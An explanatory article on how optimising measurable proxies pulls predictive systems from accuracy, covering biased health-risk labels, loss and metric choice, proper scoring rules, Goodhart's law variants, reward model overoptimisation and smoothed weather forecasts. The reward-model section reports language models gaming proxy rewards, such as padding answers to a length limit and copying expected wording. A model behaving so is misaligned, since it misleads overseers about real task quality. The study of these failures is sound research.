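# How optimising a measurable proxy pulls predictive systems away from accuracy

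## Targets, proxies and what a loss function asks for

A predictive system uses data to make a statement about something unknown, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next week's demand for a product, the answer to a question or whether a user will value a video. Developers build such systems by optimisation, which means choosing a number that a computer can calculate from data and adjusting the system until that number is as good as they can make it. The number usually differs from what they care about, because what they care about is hard to observe, expensive to record or hard to express mathematically. The difference often does little harm, but researchers have documented cases in weather forecasting, retail, medicine, recommendation systems and language models where the number improved while the system became less accurate.

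The *target* is the quantity or property that people want the system to represent accurately. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target that developers use to train, select or judge a system. A *loss function* computes the number that training minimises. A common one is *mean squared error* (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. A *metric* is a number that people compute from finished forecasts to report or compare their quality. The same formula can serve as both loss function and metric, as MSE often does.

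Machine-learning texts use the word "target" differently. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who use "target variable" to mean the outcome an algorithm learns to predict from past examples. That outcome may itself be a proxy, so it is safer to call the recorded outcome the *label* and keep "target" for what people actually want to know.

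A proxy can enter when developers choose the label a system learns from, when they choose the loss function that penalises its errors on that label, and when they or their customers choose the metric used to decide which finished model goes into use.

### The label

In October 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which remains the standard case of a label that differed from its target. Health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. The algorithm in the study gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital that supplied the data automatically identified patients above the 97th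 percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The target was each patient's need for care, but the label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The sample held 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, which were the label the algorithm was trained to predict. Costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. But Black patients at the 97th percentile were sicker, with 4.8 active chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for White patients. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this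 difference to barriers to care and to patients' relations with the health system. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are, and improving its spending predictions will not correct the error.

To measure the effect, the team simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is probably more than any real system could achieve, since the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance. The team also trained new models that differed only in the label they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted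 active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was less accurate on cost, and its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. However, that group had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

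Cost was a reasonable choice of label, because the programmes exist partly to save money, sicker patients cost more on average, and insurers already hold the figures. The team's count of chronic conditions was a better proxy for the purpose, but it was still a proxy, since it ignores severity and much else that makes up health. How much a label can be improved depends on why the target is missing from the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that somebody could measure but has not, such as detailed health needs. Money and effort can supply labels for the second kind, but every available label for true criminal behaviour is a proxy.

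Ordinary testing tends to miss a bad label, because testers usually score the model against the same label that trained it. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives further examples. St George's Medical School trained an admissions algorithm on its own past decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. The UK's welfare department wanted to detect fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy, which includes honest mistakes as well as deceit. Coston proposes a statistical test that does not require observing the target. It compares how well a model predicts acceptable stand-ins for the target with how well it predicts something it should not, such as race. On admissions data, the test showed that the model predicted the acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same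 for race. The race result is inconclusive, because Coston designed the test to avoid wrongly validating a model, even if it sometimes fails to validate a sound one.

### The training loss

A proxy can diverge from the target even when the label is perfect. Suppose a shop wants to know how many units of a product it will sell tomorrow, and it has exact records of its past daily sales. Tomorrow's sales are still uncertain, but the forecast has to be a single number, and the loss function determines which number scores best.

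Suppose the shop sells 0 units with probability 0.6 and 5 units with probability 0.4. Average sales are 2 units. The expected penalties for three forecasts are as follows.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 15 |

If customers ask a shop for no units on 60% of days and five units on the other 40%, a daily forecast x between 0 and 5 has an expected absolute error of 0.6x + 0.4(5 − x) = 2 + 0.2x, which is smallest at x = 0. Its expected squared error is 0.6x² + 0.4(5 − x)² = (x − 2)² + 6, which is smallest at x = 2. A shop that followed the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error would stock nothing, even though customers ask for two units a day on average.

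Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error. The expected squared error of a forecast equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. No forecast can change the variance, so the best forecast is the mean. For absolute error, raising the forecast slightly increases the error whenever the outcome lies below it and reduces the error by the same amount whenever the outcome lies above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error until half the probability lies on each side, which happens at the median. In the shop, the probability of a zero outcome is more than half, so the median is zero.

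This matters in practice for slow-selling products. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016), a talk on daily retail sales, considers products that sell on average 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units a day under a standard model of random counts. The forecast that minimises expected absolute error is 0 for all three. Several popular business measures only rescale the absolute error, so their best forecast is also 0. The abstract of the full paper, *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, calls these measures "inherently unsuitable for count data".

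The error also grows when a company adds forecasts up. A chain with 100 independent shops like the one above would sell about 200 units a day, but the shop forecasts that minimise absolute error would add up to 0. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) explains that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but medians do not in general add up this way. The same commentary gives an example in which the forecaster's belief about the future is a skewed distribution with a mean of 2. Given that belief, a forecast of 2 minimises the expected squared error, about 1.68 minimises the absolute error, and about 0.69 minimises the percentage error, which divides each miss by the outcome.

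Squared error can also be the wrong loss. It favours forecasting the mean, which here is 2 units, a number the shop never sells. In weather models, forecasting the mean smooths out detail. Two units is also not the best amount to stock for tomorrow. If each unsold unit costs the shop an amount a and each missed sale an amount b, the expected cost of stocking x units is 0.6ax + 0.4b(5 − x). This is a straight line in x, so the cheapest choice is at one end: 5 units if a missed sale costs more than 1.5 times as much as an unsold unit, and none if it costs less. The shop needs the probabilities to work this out, and neither point forecast contains them.

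### The metric that picks the winner

*Are you sure you're precise?* (2019), a post on a site for users of the statistical language R, points out that the choice of loss matters in evaluation as well as in training, though some practitioners treat evaluation as a separate matter. Picking the model with the lowest absolute error from a dozen candidates means picking the one whose forecasts lie closest to the median, whatever loss the candidates were trained on.

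*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how serious this problem can be. It simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scores three forecasters, with lower scores being better. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the price, including that day's volatility, and forecasts the true mean. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

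| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

Percentage error divides each miss by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. The pessimist and the optimist both know nothing, yet the pessimist has the lowest absolute and percentage errors, and the optimist has the lowest relative error. The statistician comes first only on squared error, and does so because they happened to report a mean.

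"The most accurate forecaster" has no definite meaning until somebody has chosen which summary of the future they want and how to penalise errors. But this does not make skill arbitrary. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge, but also learns the metric beforehand and reports whichever summary scores best on it. This forecaster has the best score, or ties for it, on every metric, with 0.86 on absolute error and 0.75 on relative error. Under percentage error, the best strategy is to forecast almost exactly zero every day, which suggests a flaw in that metric.

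Because of that result, Gneiting advises whoever commissions a forecast either to announce the metric in advance or to name the summary they want and use a *consistent* metric for it. A metric is consistent if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports that summary. A few summaries have no consistent metric, including conditional value-at-risk, which is popular in finance and is roughly the average loss in the worst cases.

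Practice is far from this and differs by field. Gneiting found 63 papers in the 2008 *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecast performance by an average score, and 58 of them used squared error. Of the businesses and organisations in a 2007 survey that he cites, 44% used percentage error, 36% absolute error and 9% squared error. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports that some papers at leading machine learning conferences, including prize-winners, used percentage error on data for which it is clearly inadequate. In health care, the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used risk algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. A buyer who relied on that comparison would have judged the algorithms by the same proxy that their developers had trained them on.

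There is evidence that the choice of metric matters less than the theory suggests. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical comparison in which different error measures ranked forecasting methods with only small discrepancies. This is compatible with the theory, because the mean and median coincide in a symmetric distribution, so a metric that rewards forecasting one also rewards forecasting the other. The choice matters more when outcomes are skewed, as with slow sales, volatile prices or heavy rain, and an average ranking over many ordinary series may not reflect those cases well.

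### Scoring probabilities

If no single number serves every purpose, a forecaster can report probabilities instead. Kolassa compares two models of a product's daily sales, both with a median of 0 and a mean of 0.4 units. The best point forecast for either model is therefore 0 under absolute error and 0.4 under squared error. But the chance of selling more than three units is 0.00078 under one model and 0.026 under the other, about 34 times as high. A manager deciding how much safety stock to hold needs to know which model is right.

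Probability forecasts need a different kind of score. A *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports their true belief, and it is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define these rules for scores where higher is better. Much of the later work reverses the scale so that lower is better, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) remarks that such scores should perhaps be called loss functions.

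The Brier score is the simplest example. It is the squared error of a stated probability. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, let p be the forecaster's true belief that it will happen, and let q be the probability the forecaster states. The score is (q − y)², and the forecaster expects it to be

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest forecast minimises the expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Absolute error is not strictly proper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q falls whenever p is below one half. A forecaster who believes the shop has a 40% chance of making a sale would therefore minimise expected absolute error by forecasting 0%.

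The leftover term p(1 − p) comes from the forecaster's uncertainty and remains whatever forecast they report. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022) criticises businesses for reporting errors without considering how low they could have been with the information available.

Proper scores combine two qualities that forecasters also examine separately. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Sharpness* is how concentrated or detailed a forecast is. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes sharpness as a property of the forecast only, and calibration as a relation between forecasts and observations. The field's usual maxim, from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, is to make forecasts as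 sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

The shop example shows why a forecaster needs both calibration and sharpness. The shop makes a sale on 40% of days. Suppose the true chance is 80% on the busiest third of days and 20% on the rest. A forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell busy days from quiet ones, and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. One who says 80% on busy days and 20% on quiet ones is also calibrated, but sharper, and scores 0.16. A third, who says 100% on busy days and 0% on quiet ones, is sharper still but badly calibrated. This forecaster scores 0.20, which is better than the first forecaster's score. A good score on a proper rule therefore doesn't prove calibration, which is a reason to check calibration directly.

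Calibration also depends on the label. The health algorithm's scores were well calibrated across racial groups for spending but poorly calibrated for illness in the same patients. People can also repair a system's calibration without making the system more useful.

### Goodhart's law

Writers on proxies usually cite Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and began to target the money supply, which they could influence more directly. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had the steadiest relationship with national income. According to Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any regular pattern found in past data "will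 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, traces the first reference to the law to the paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, so it is the proxy rather than the thing the proxy stands for.

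Goodhart described a regularity that held until someone tried to use it for control. People whose behaviour a central bank tries to control have reason to change what they do, and officials who have announced a goal have reason to make it look as though they met it. Neither happened in the hospital and retail examples. Black patients already cost less than equally ill White patients before anyone trained an algorithm on spending, and forecasting the median already minimised expected absolute error before any retailer adopted that measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accordingly treat the law as a name for several distinct failures.

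## When optimising a proxy harms the target

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four kinds. In each, a proxy that tracked the target in past data stops tracking it once somebody optimises the proxy.

In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals the target plus noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing noise that happened to raise it. This affects every imperfect proxy. For example, a retailer might try 1,000 demand models on one month of sales and keep the one with the smallest error. That model is probably good, but luck almost certainly helped it too, so its error will tend to rise the next month.

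In the *extremal* kind, optimisation moves the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so a damage forecast fitted to ordinary days goes wrong in the worst storms. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a curve may be close in the middle of the data but far off at the ends, where optimisation pushes the system.

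In the *causal* kind, the person using the proxy acts on it and so breaks its link to the target. A model may correctly predict where the wind is strongest, but a developer who builds many turbines there will slow the wind.

In the *adversarial* kind, other people respond to the proxy for their own reasons. If a marketplace predicts a product's quality from its reviews, sellers can buy reviews.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise just from picking among a fixed set of candidates, without anyone intervening in the world. Training a model is largely picking the candidate with the best score. Most of the mathematics of Goodhart's law is about these two effects.

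### Selecting on a noisy score

Let V be a candidate's true value and let the proxy be M = V + E, where E is an error. Suppose V and E are independent standard normal variables, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on the proxy. V and E contribute equally on average, so the winner's true value averages half of that, or 2.3. For other normal distributions, the average share of a high score's excess over the mean that comes from V is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

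Selecting directly on V would find a candidate worth 3.24. Selecting on the proxy gives up about 29% of the possible gain, and the score overstates the winner's value by a factor of two. But selecting on the proxy does no harm, because a higher score always means a higher expected V.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In this example, that means halving every score. This corrects the estimates without changing the winner, because all the errors have the same variance. When the variances differ, the correction can change the winner. A candidate that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2. One that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.4, so it is the better choice.

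The outcome is very different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, doubling an already large error makes it only about eight times rarer. This distribution has a variance of 3, so the table also gives results for a normal error with the same variance.

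| Number of candidates | Winner's average V, normal error, variance 1 | Winner's average V, normal error, variance 3 | Winner's average V, heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.03 |

With a heavy-tailed error, the highest-scoring of a million candidates is barely better than one picked at random. Its proxy score averages about 140, nearly all of it error. This happens because large values of V become rare much faster than large values of E. Values of V above 4 are about 40 times rarer than values above 3, and the drop gets steeper with each further point. Errors above 11 are only about a quarter rarer than errors above 10. Among high scores, a higher score is therefore much more likely to come from a larger error than from a larger V. The expected V of a candidate peaks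 at about 1 when its score is near 3, then falls to 0.7 at a score of 6 and 0.2 at a score of 20.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If V and the error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the score needed for selection rises, the average V of the selected candidates eventually returns to the average for all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected candidates grows without bound.

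### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model, M = V + E with independent terms, under several pairs of distributions. They examine how the correlation between proxy and target changes among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks. They call the effect *weak* if the correlation goes to zero, because further optimisation is then useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, because further optimisation then does damage.

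| Target | Error | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The target keeps improving, while the correlation falls to zero very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The target improves, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The target improves, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
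| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

The negative correlations come from a property of power laws: the average amount by which a value exceeds a threshold grows with the threshold. If only candidates scoring at least m are kept, a candidate with a true value of g needs an error of at least m − g, and its error exceeds that minimum by an average amount proportional to m − g. Poor candidates need larger errors to be kept, so on average they exceed m by more and end up with the highest scores.

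El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for a bounded target and a power-law error. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply everywhere. In one of their examples where the target also follows a power law, the harm appears only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

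They also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to want what it has already shown. The proxy understated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8, which many analysts would find reassuring. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the target, while the highest target score of any version was 56,539.

Comparing the thickness of the tails is not enough to predict the outcome when the error depends on the target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it reads the theoretical results as suggesting that relative tail thickness mainly determines the outcome. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every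 value of V, yet nearly all the very highest scores come from mediocre candidates, because only they have errors and an error of 8 is far more likely than a V of 8.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the earlier model to errors that depend on the target. When target and error are jointly normal and the target has the larger variance, the target keeps improving under selection even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero among the top scorers. They call this case *benign*. A fading correlation among top scorers is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the target is low. Optimising the proxy then drives the target to its minimum, and the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

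### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and ignore others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose proxy covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but a shared limit constrains all the attributes, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the limit allows.

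If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and improve its score. The person's loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

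One example is a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. No attribute can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which each start at 1, while diversity and well-being each start at 7.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
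|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the platform starts with too little revenue and engagement quality. Further optimisation then leaves the platform worse off than at the start, even though the proxy rises throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any sufficiently small change that raises such a partial proxy also raises utility under certain conditions. The proxy must cover the attributes with the highest *sensitivity* at the current state, and value them as the person does. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of the shared resource spent on it. Returns must not increase as an attribute grows. The machine must also be efficient, lowering an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise the proxy.

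In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). It starts at 0.5 for the two attributes in the proxy and 0.07 for the two omitted ones. The guarantee lasts until all four attributes reach 5, when somebody has to change the proxy or stop the machine. Without the efficiency assumption, the machine might wreck an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, and the only policy safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. Designers could instead forbid any change to the omitted attributes, but they would need to know what those attributes are.

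### Proxies with the same optimum as the target

Many differences between a proxy and its target are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the target plus a constant. This proxy ranks candidates correctly even though every value is wrong, so selecting on it cannot systematically lower the target.

In classification, a proxy can rank some models wrongly and still lead to the right one. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a label y is +1 or −1 from the sign of a score f. The target, the share of wrong predictions, is hard to minimise directly because it jumps when f crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, so training has no slope to follow. Developers instead minimise a smoother *surrogate loss* φ(yf), such as the squared loss (1 − yf)².

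Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex surrogate leads to the best possible classifier exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. To see why, take a group of cases that look identical to the classifier, and let p be the share with the label +1. The expected loss is

pφ(f) + (1 − p)φ(−f),

and its slope at f = 0 is (2p − 1)φ′(0). If p is more than one half, this slope is negative, so the loss falls as f rises above zero. Convexity means that no negative f can do better. Minimising the surrogate therefore gives a positive score and the decision +1, which is also the decision with the fewest errors. If p is less than one half, the same argument gives −1.

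They also bounded the excess error rate of a classifier that has not reached the minimum loss. For squared loss, the square of the excess error rate is at most the excess loss, so a classifier whose loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has an error rate within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible.

These results apply to models flexible enough to get close to the minimum loss. A straight-line classifier may not be flexible enough, and the line with the lowest squared loss can make more mistakes than another line. Squared loss penalises a correct score of 3 on a positive case as heavily as a wrong score of −1, since both give a loss of 4. A rigid model fitted this way may therefore get some easy cases wrong, because correcting them would push the scores of other cases too far in the right direction. The theorem also takes the error rate as the target, which is inappropriate if, say, missing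 a disease is worse than raising a false alarm.

### Reward models

Researchers have measured overoptimisation most thoroughly in *reward models*. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score to improve a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, then optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

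They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first formula is a parabola. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β), then declines, and is back where it started at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

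Independent normal errors could not have produced the decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues found indirect support in two open reward models, whose score distributions were broadly consistent with light tails, though random text gave ambiguous results for one model. Independent errors with light tails would not cause a decline either, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on answer quality. They could not search all possible answers, so rare, enormous errors remain possible.

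*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log N, K), where N is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning resembles the example of the best of 1,000 candidates. N comparisons carry information about at most 2N answers, and the best of 2N normally distributed values is only about √(2 log 2N) standard deviations above the mean. Making good use of twice the divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

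The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log N explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log N and 57.1% for N itself. Returns clearly diminish sharply, but the exact formula is less certain. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

New data can also help during optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation shrinks when developers repeatedly retrain the reward model, but the gains begin to level off after three rounds. That study also used a gold model in place of people. *RePO* (2025) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in a method with no separate reward model. The curve is therefore less likely to be a quirk of gold reward models, although the judge was still a language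 model.

The target does not always improve at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy based on surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Training had increased the surface features until the answers reached their length limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar result by Wahi (2026), in which a revised prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

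*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much best-of-n selection must lower the true reward, and proposes a method for choosing a milder setting. Under other conditions, the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an extremely capable system that optimises a fixed proxy for outcomes in a complex environment. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

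### Conditions to check in a real system

A proxy is safer to optimise when the following hold:

- The target keeps improving as selection gets stricter. Measure it directly on small samples from the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of proxy scores, and compare the averages as well as the correlations.
- The largest errors are not many times larger than typical ones, and they do not cluster where the target is poor.
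- The optimised system stays within the range of data used to build the proxy. Answers that all reach the length limit are a bad sign.
- Nothing important that the proxy omits competes for the same space, time or money as what it includes.
- Neither the system nor the people it affects can cheaply raise the proxy alone, as a language model can when its reward is agreement with its own most common answer.
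- For a surrogate loss, the minimum coincides with the best result on the target, and the model is flexible enough to get near it.

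## Why training on squared error produces smooth forecasts

Weather forecasting is a well-measured case of a loss function pulling forecasts away from what many users want. Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the air, while newer models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, learn from past weather. These newer models are neural networks that take the current state of the global atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. They extend the forecast to ten days or more by using each output as the next input. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many use mean squared error (MSE) as their loss function.

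The learned models match or beat the best physics-based models on standard measures of accuracy, but their forecasts are too smooth. Fronts lose their sharp edges and storms come out too weak, and both problems get worse the further ahead the models forecast. More training does not fix this, because a model has to smooth its forecasts to reach the lowest possible mean squared error.

### The amplitude with the lowest error

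Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the effect for a single quantity. Let Y be the outcome, such as the difference between tomorrow's wind speed and its seasonal average, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let X be the forecast, with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the outcome. Then E[XY] = σρ, and

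Training on squared error favours forecasts that vary less than the outcomes they predict. Suppose a forecast X and an outcome Y both have mean zero, X has standard deviation σ, Y has standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Then MSE = E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ². For a fixed ρ between 0 and 1, the error is smallest when σ = ρ, so the forecast that minimises it varies less than the outcome. If fine detail is harder to predict than broad patterns, ρ is lower for the detail, and minimising squared error shrinks it more, which makes the forecast smooth.

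The correlation ρ measures how well the forecast tracks the outcome, and the standard deviation σ measures how much the forecast varies. Multiplying every forecast by a positive constant changes σ but not ρ. If the weather's standard deviation is scaled to 1, the MSE for a given positive ρ is smallest when σ = ρ, so the forecast that minimises it varies less than the weather unless the two are perfectly correlated.

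With ρ = 0.6, the options look like this.

| Forecast | σ | Share of the real variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal average every day | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Lowest-error forecast | 0.6 | 36% | 0.64 |
| Forecast with realistic variance | 1 | 100% | 0.80 |

Restoring the full variance raises the error by 25% without changing the correlation, ρ. If ρ is below 0.5, a forecast with realistic variance has an MSE above 1 and does worse than repeating the seasonal average.

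The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. The variance of the outcome is the sum of the variance of that mean, here 0.36, and the variance around it, here 0.64. Even a model that learned everything it could would therefore produce forecasts with 64% less variance than the real outcomes, because it cannot predict that part.

### The double penalty

Meteorologists explain the same effect through the *double penalty*. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability and raise the wind there by 10 units. A forecast of the full storm in the first town has no error if the storm hits that town. If it hits the second, the squared error is 200, with 100 for the storm that was missed and 100 for the storm that never came, so the expected squared error is 100. A forecast of no storm always has a squared error of 100. A forecast of 5 extra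 units in each town always has a squared error of 25 per town, or 50 in total. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is therefore a half-strength storm in both towns, even though that cannot happen.

A realistic forecast scores even worse when the storm's location is less certain. If the storm is equally likely to hit any of four towns, forecasting it at full strength in one town gives an expected squared error of 150. Forecasting no storm gives 100, and forecasting a quarter-strength storm in all four towns gives 75.

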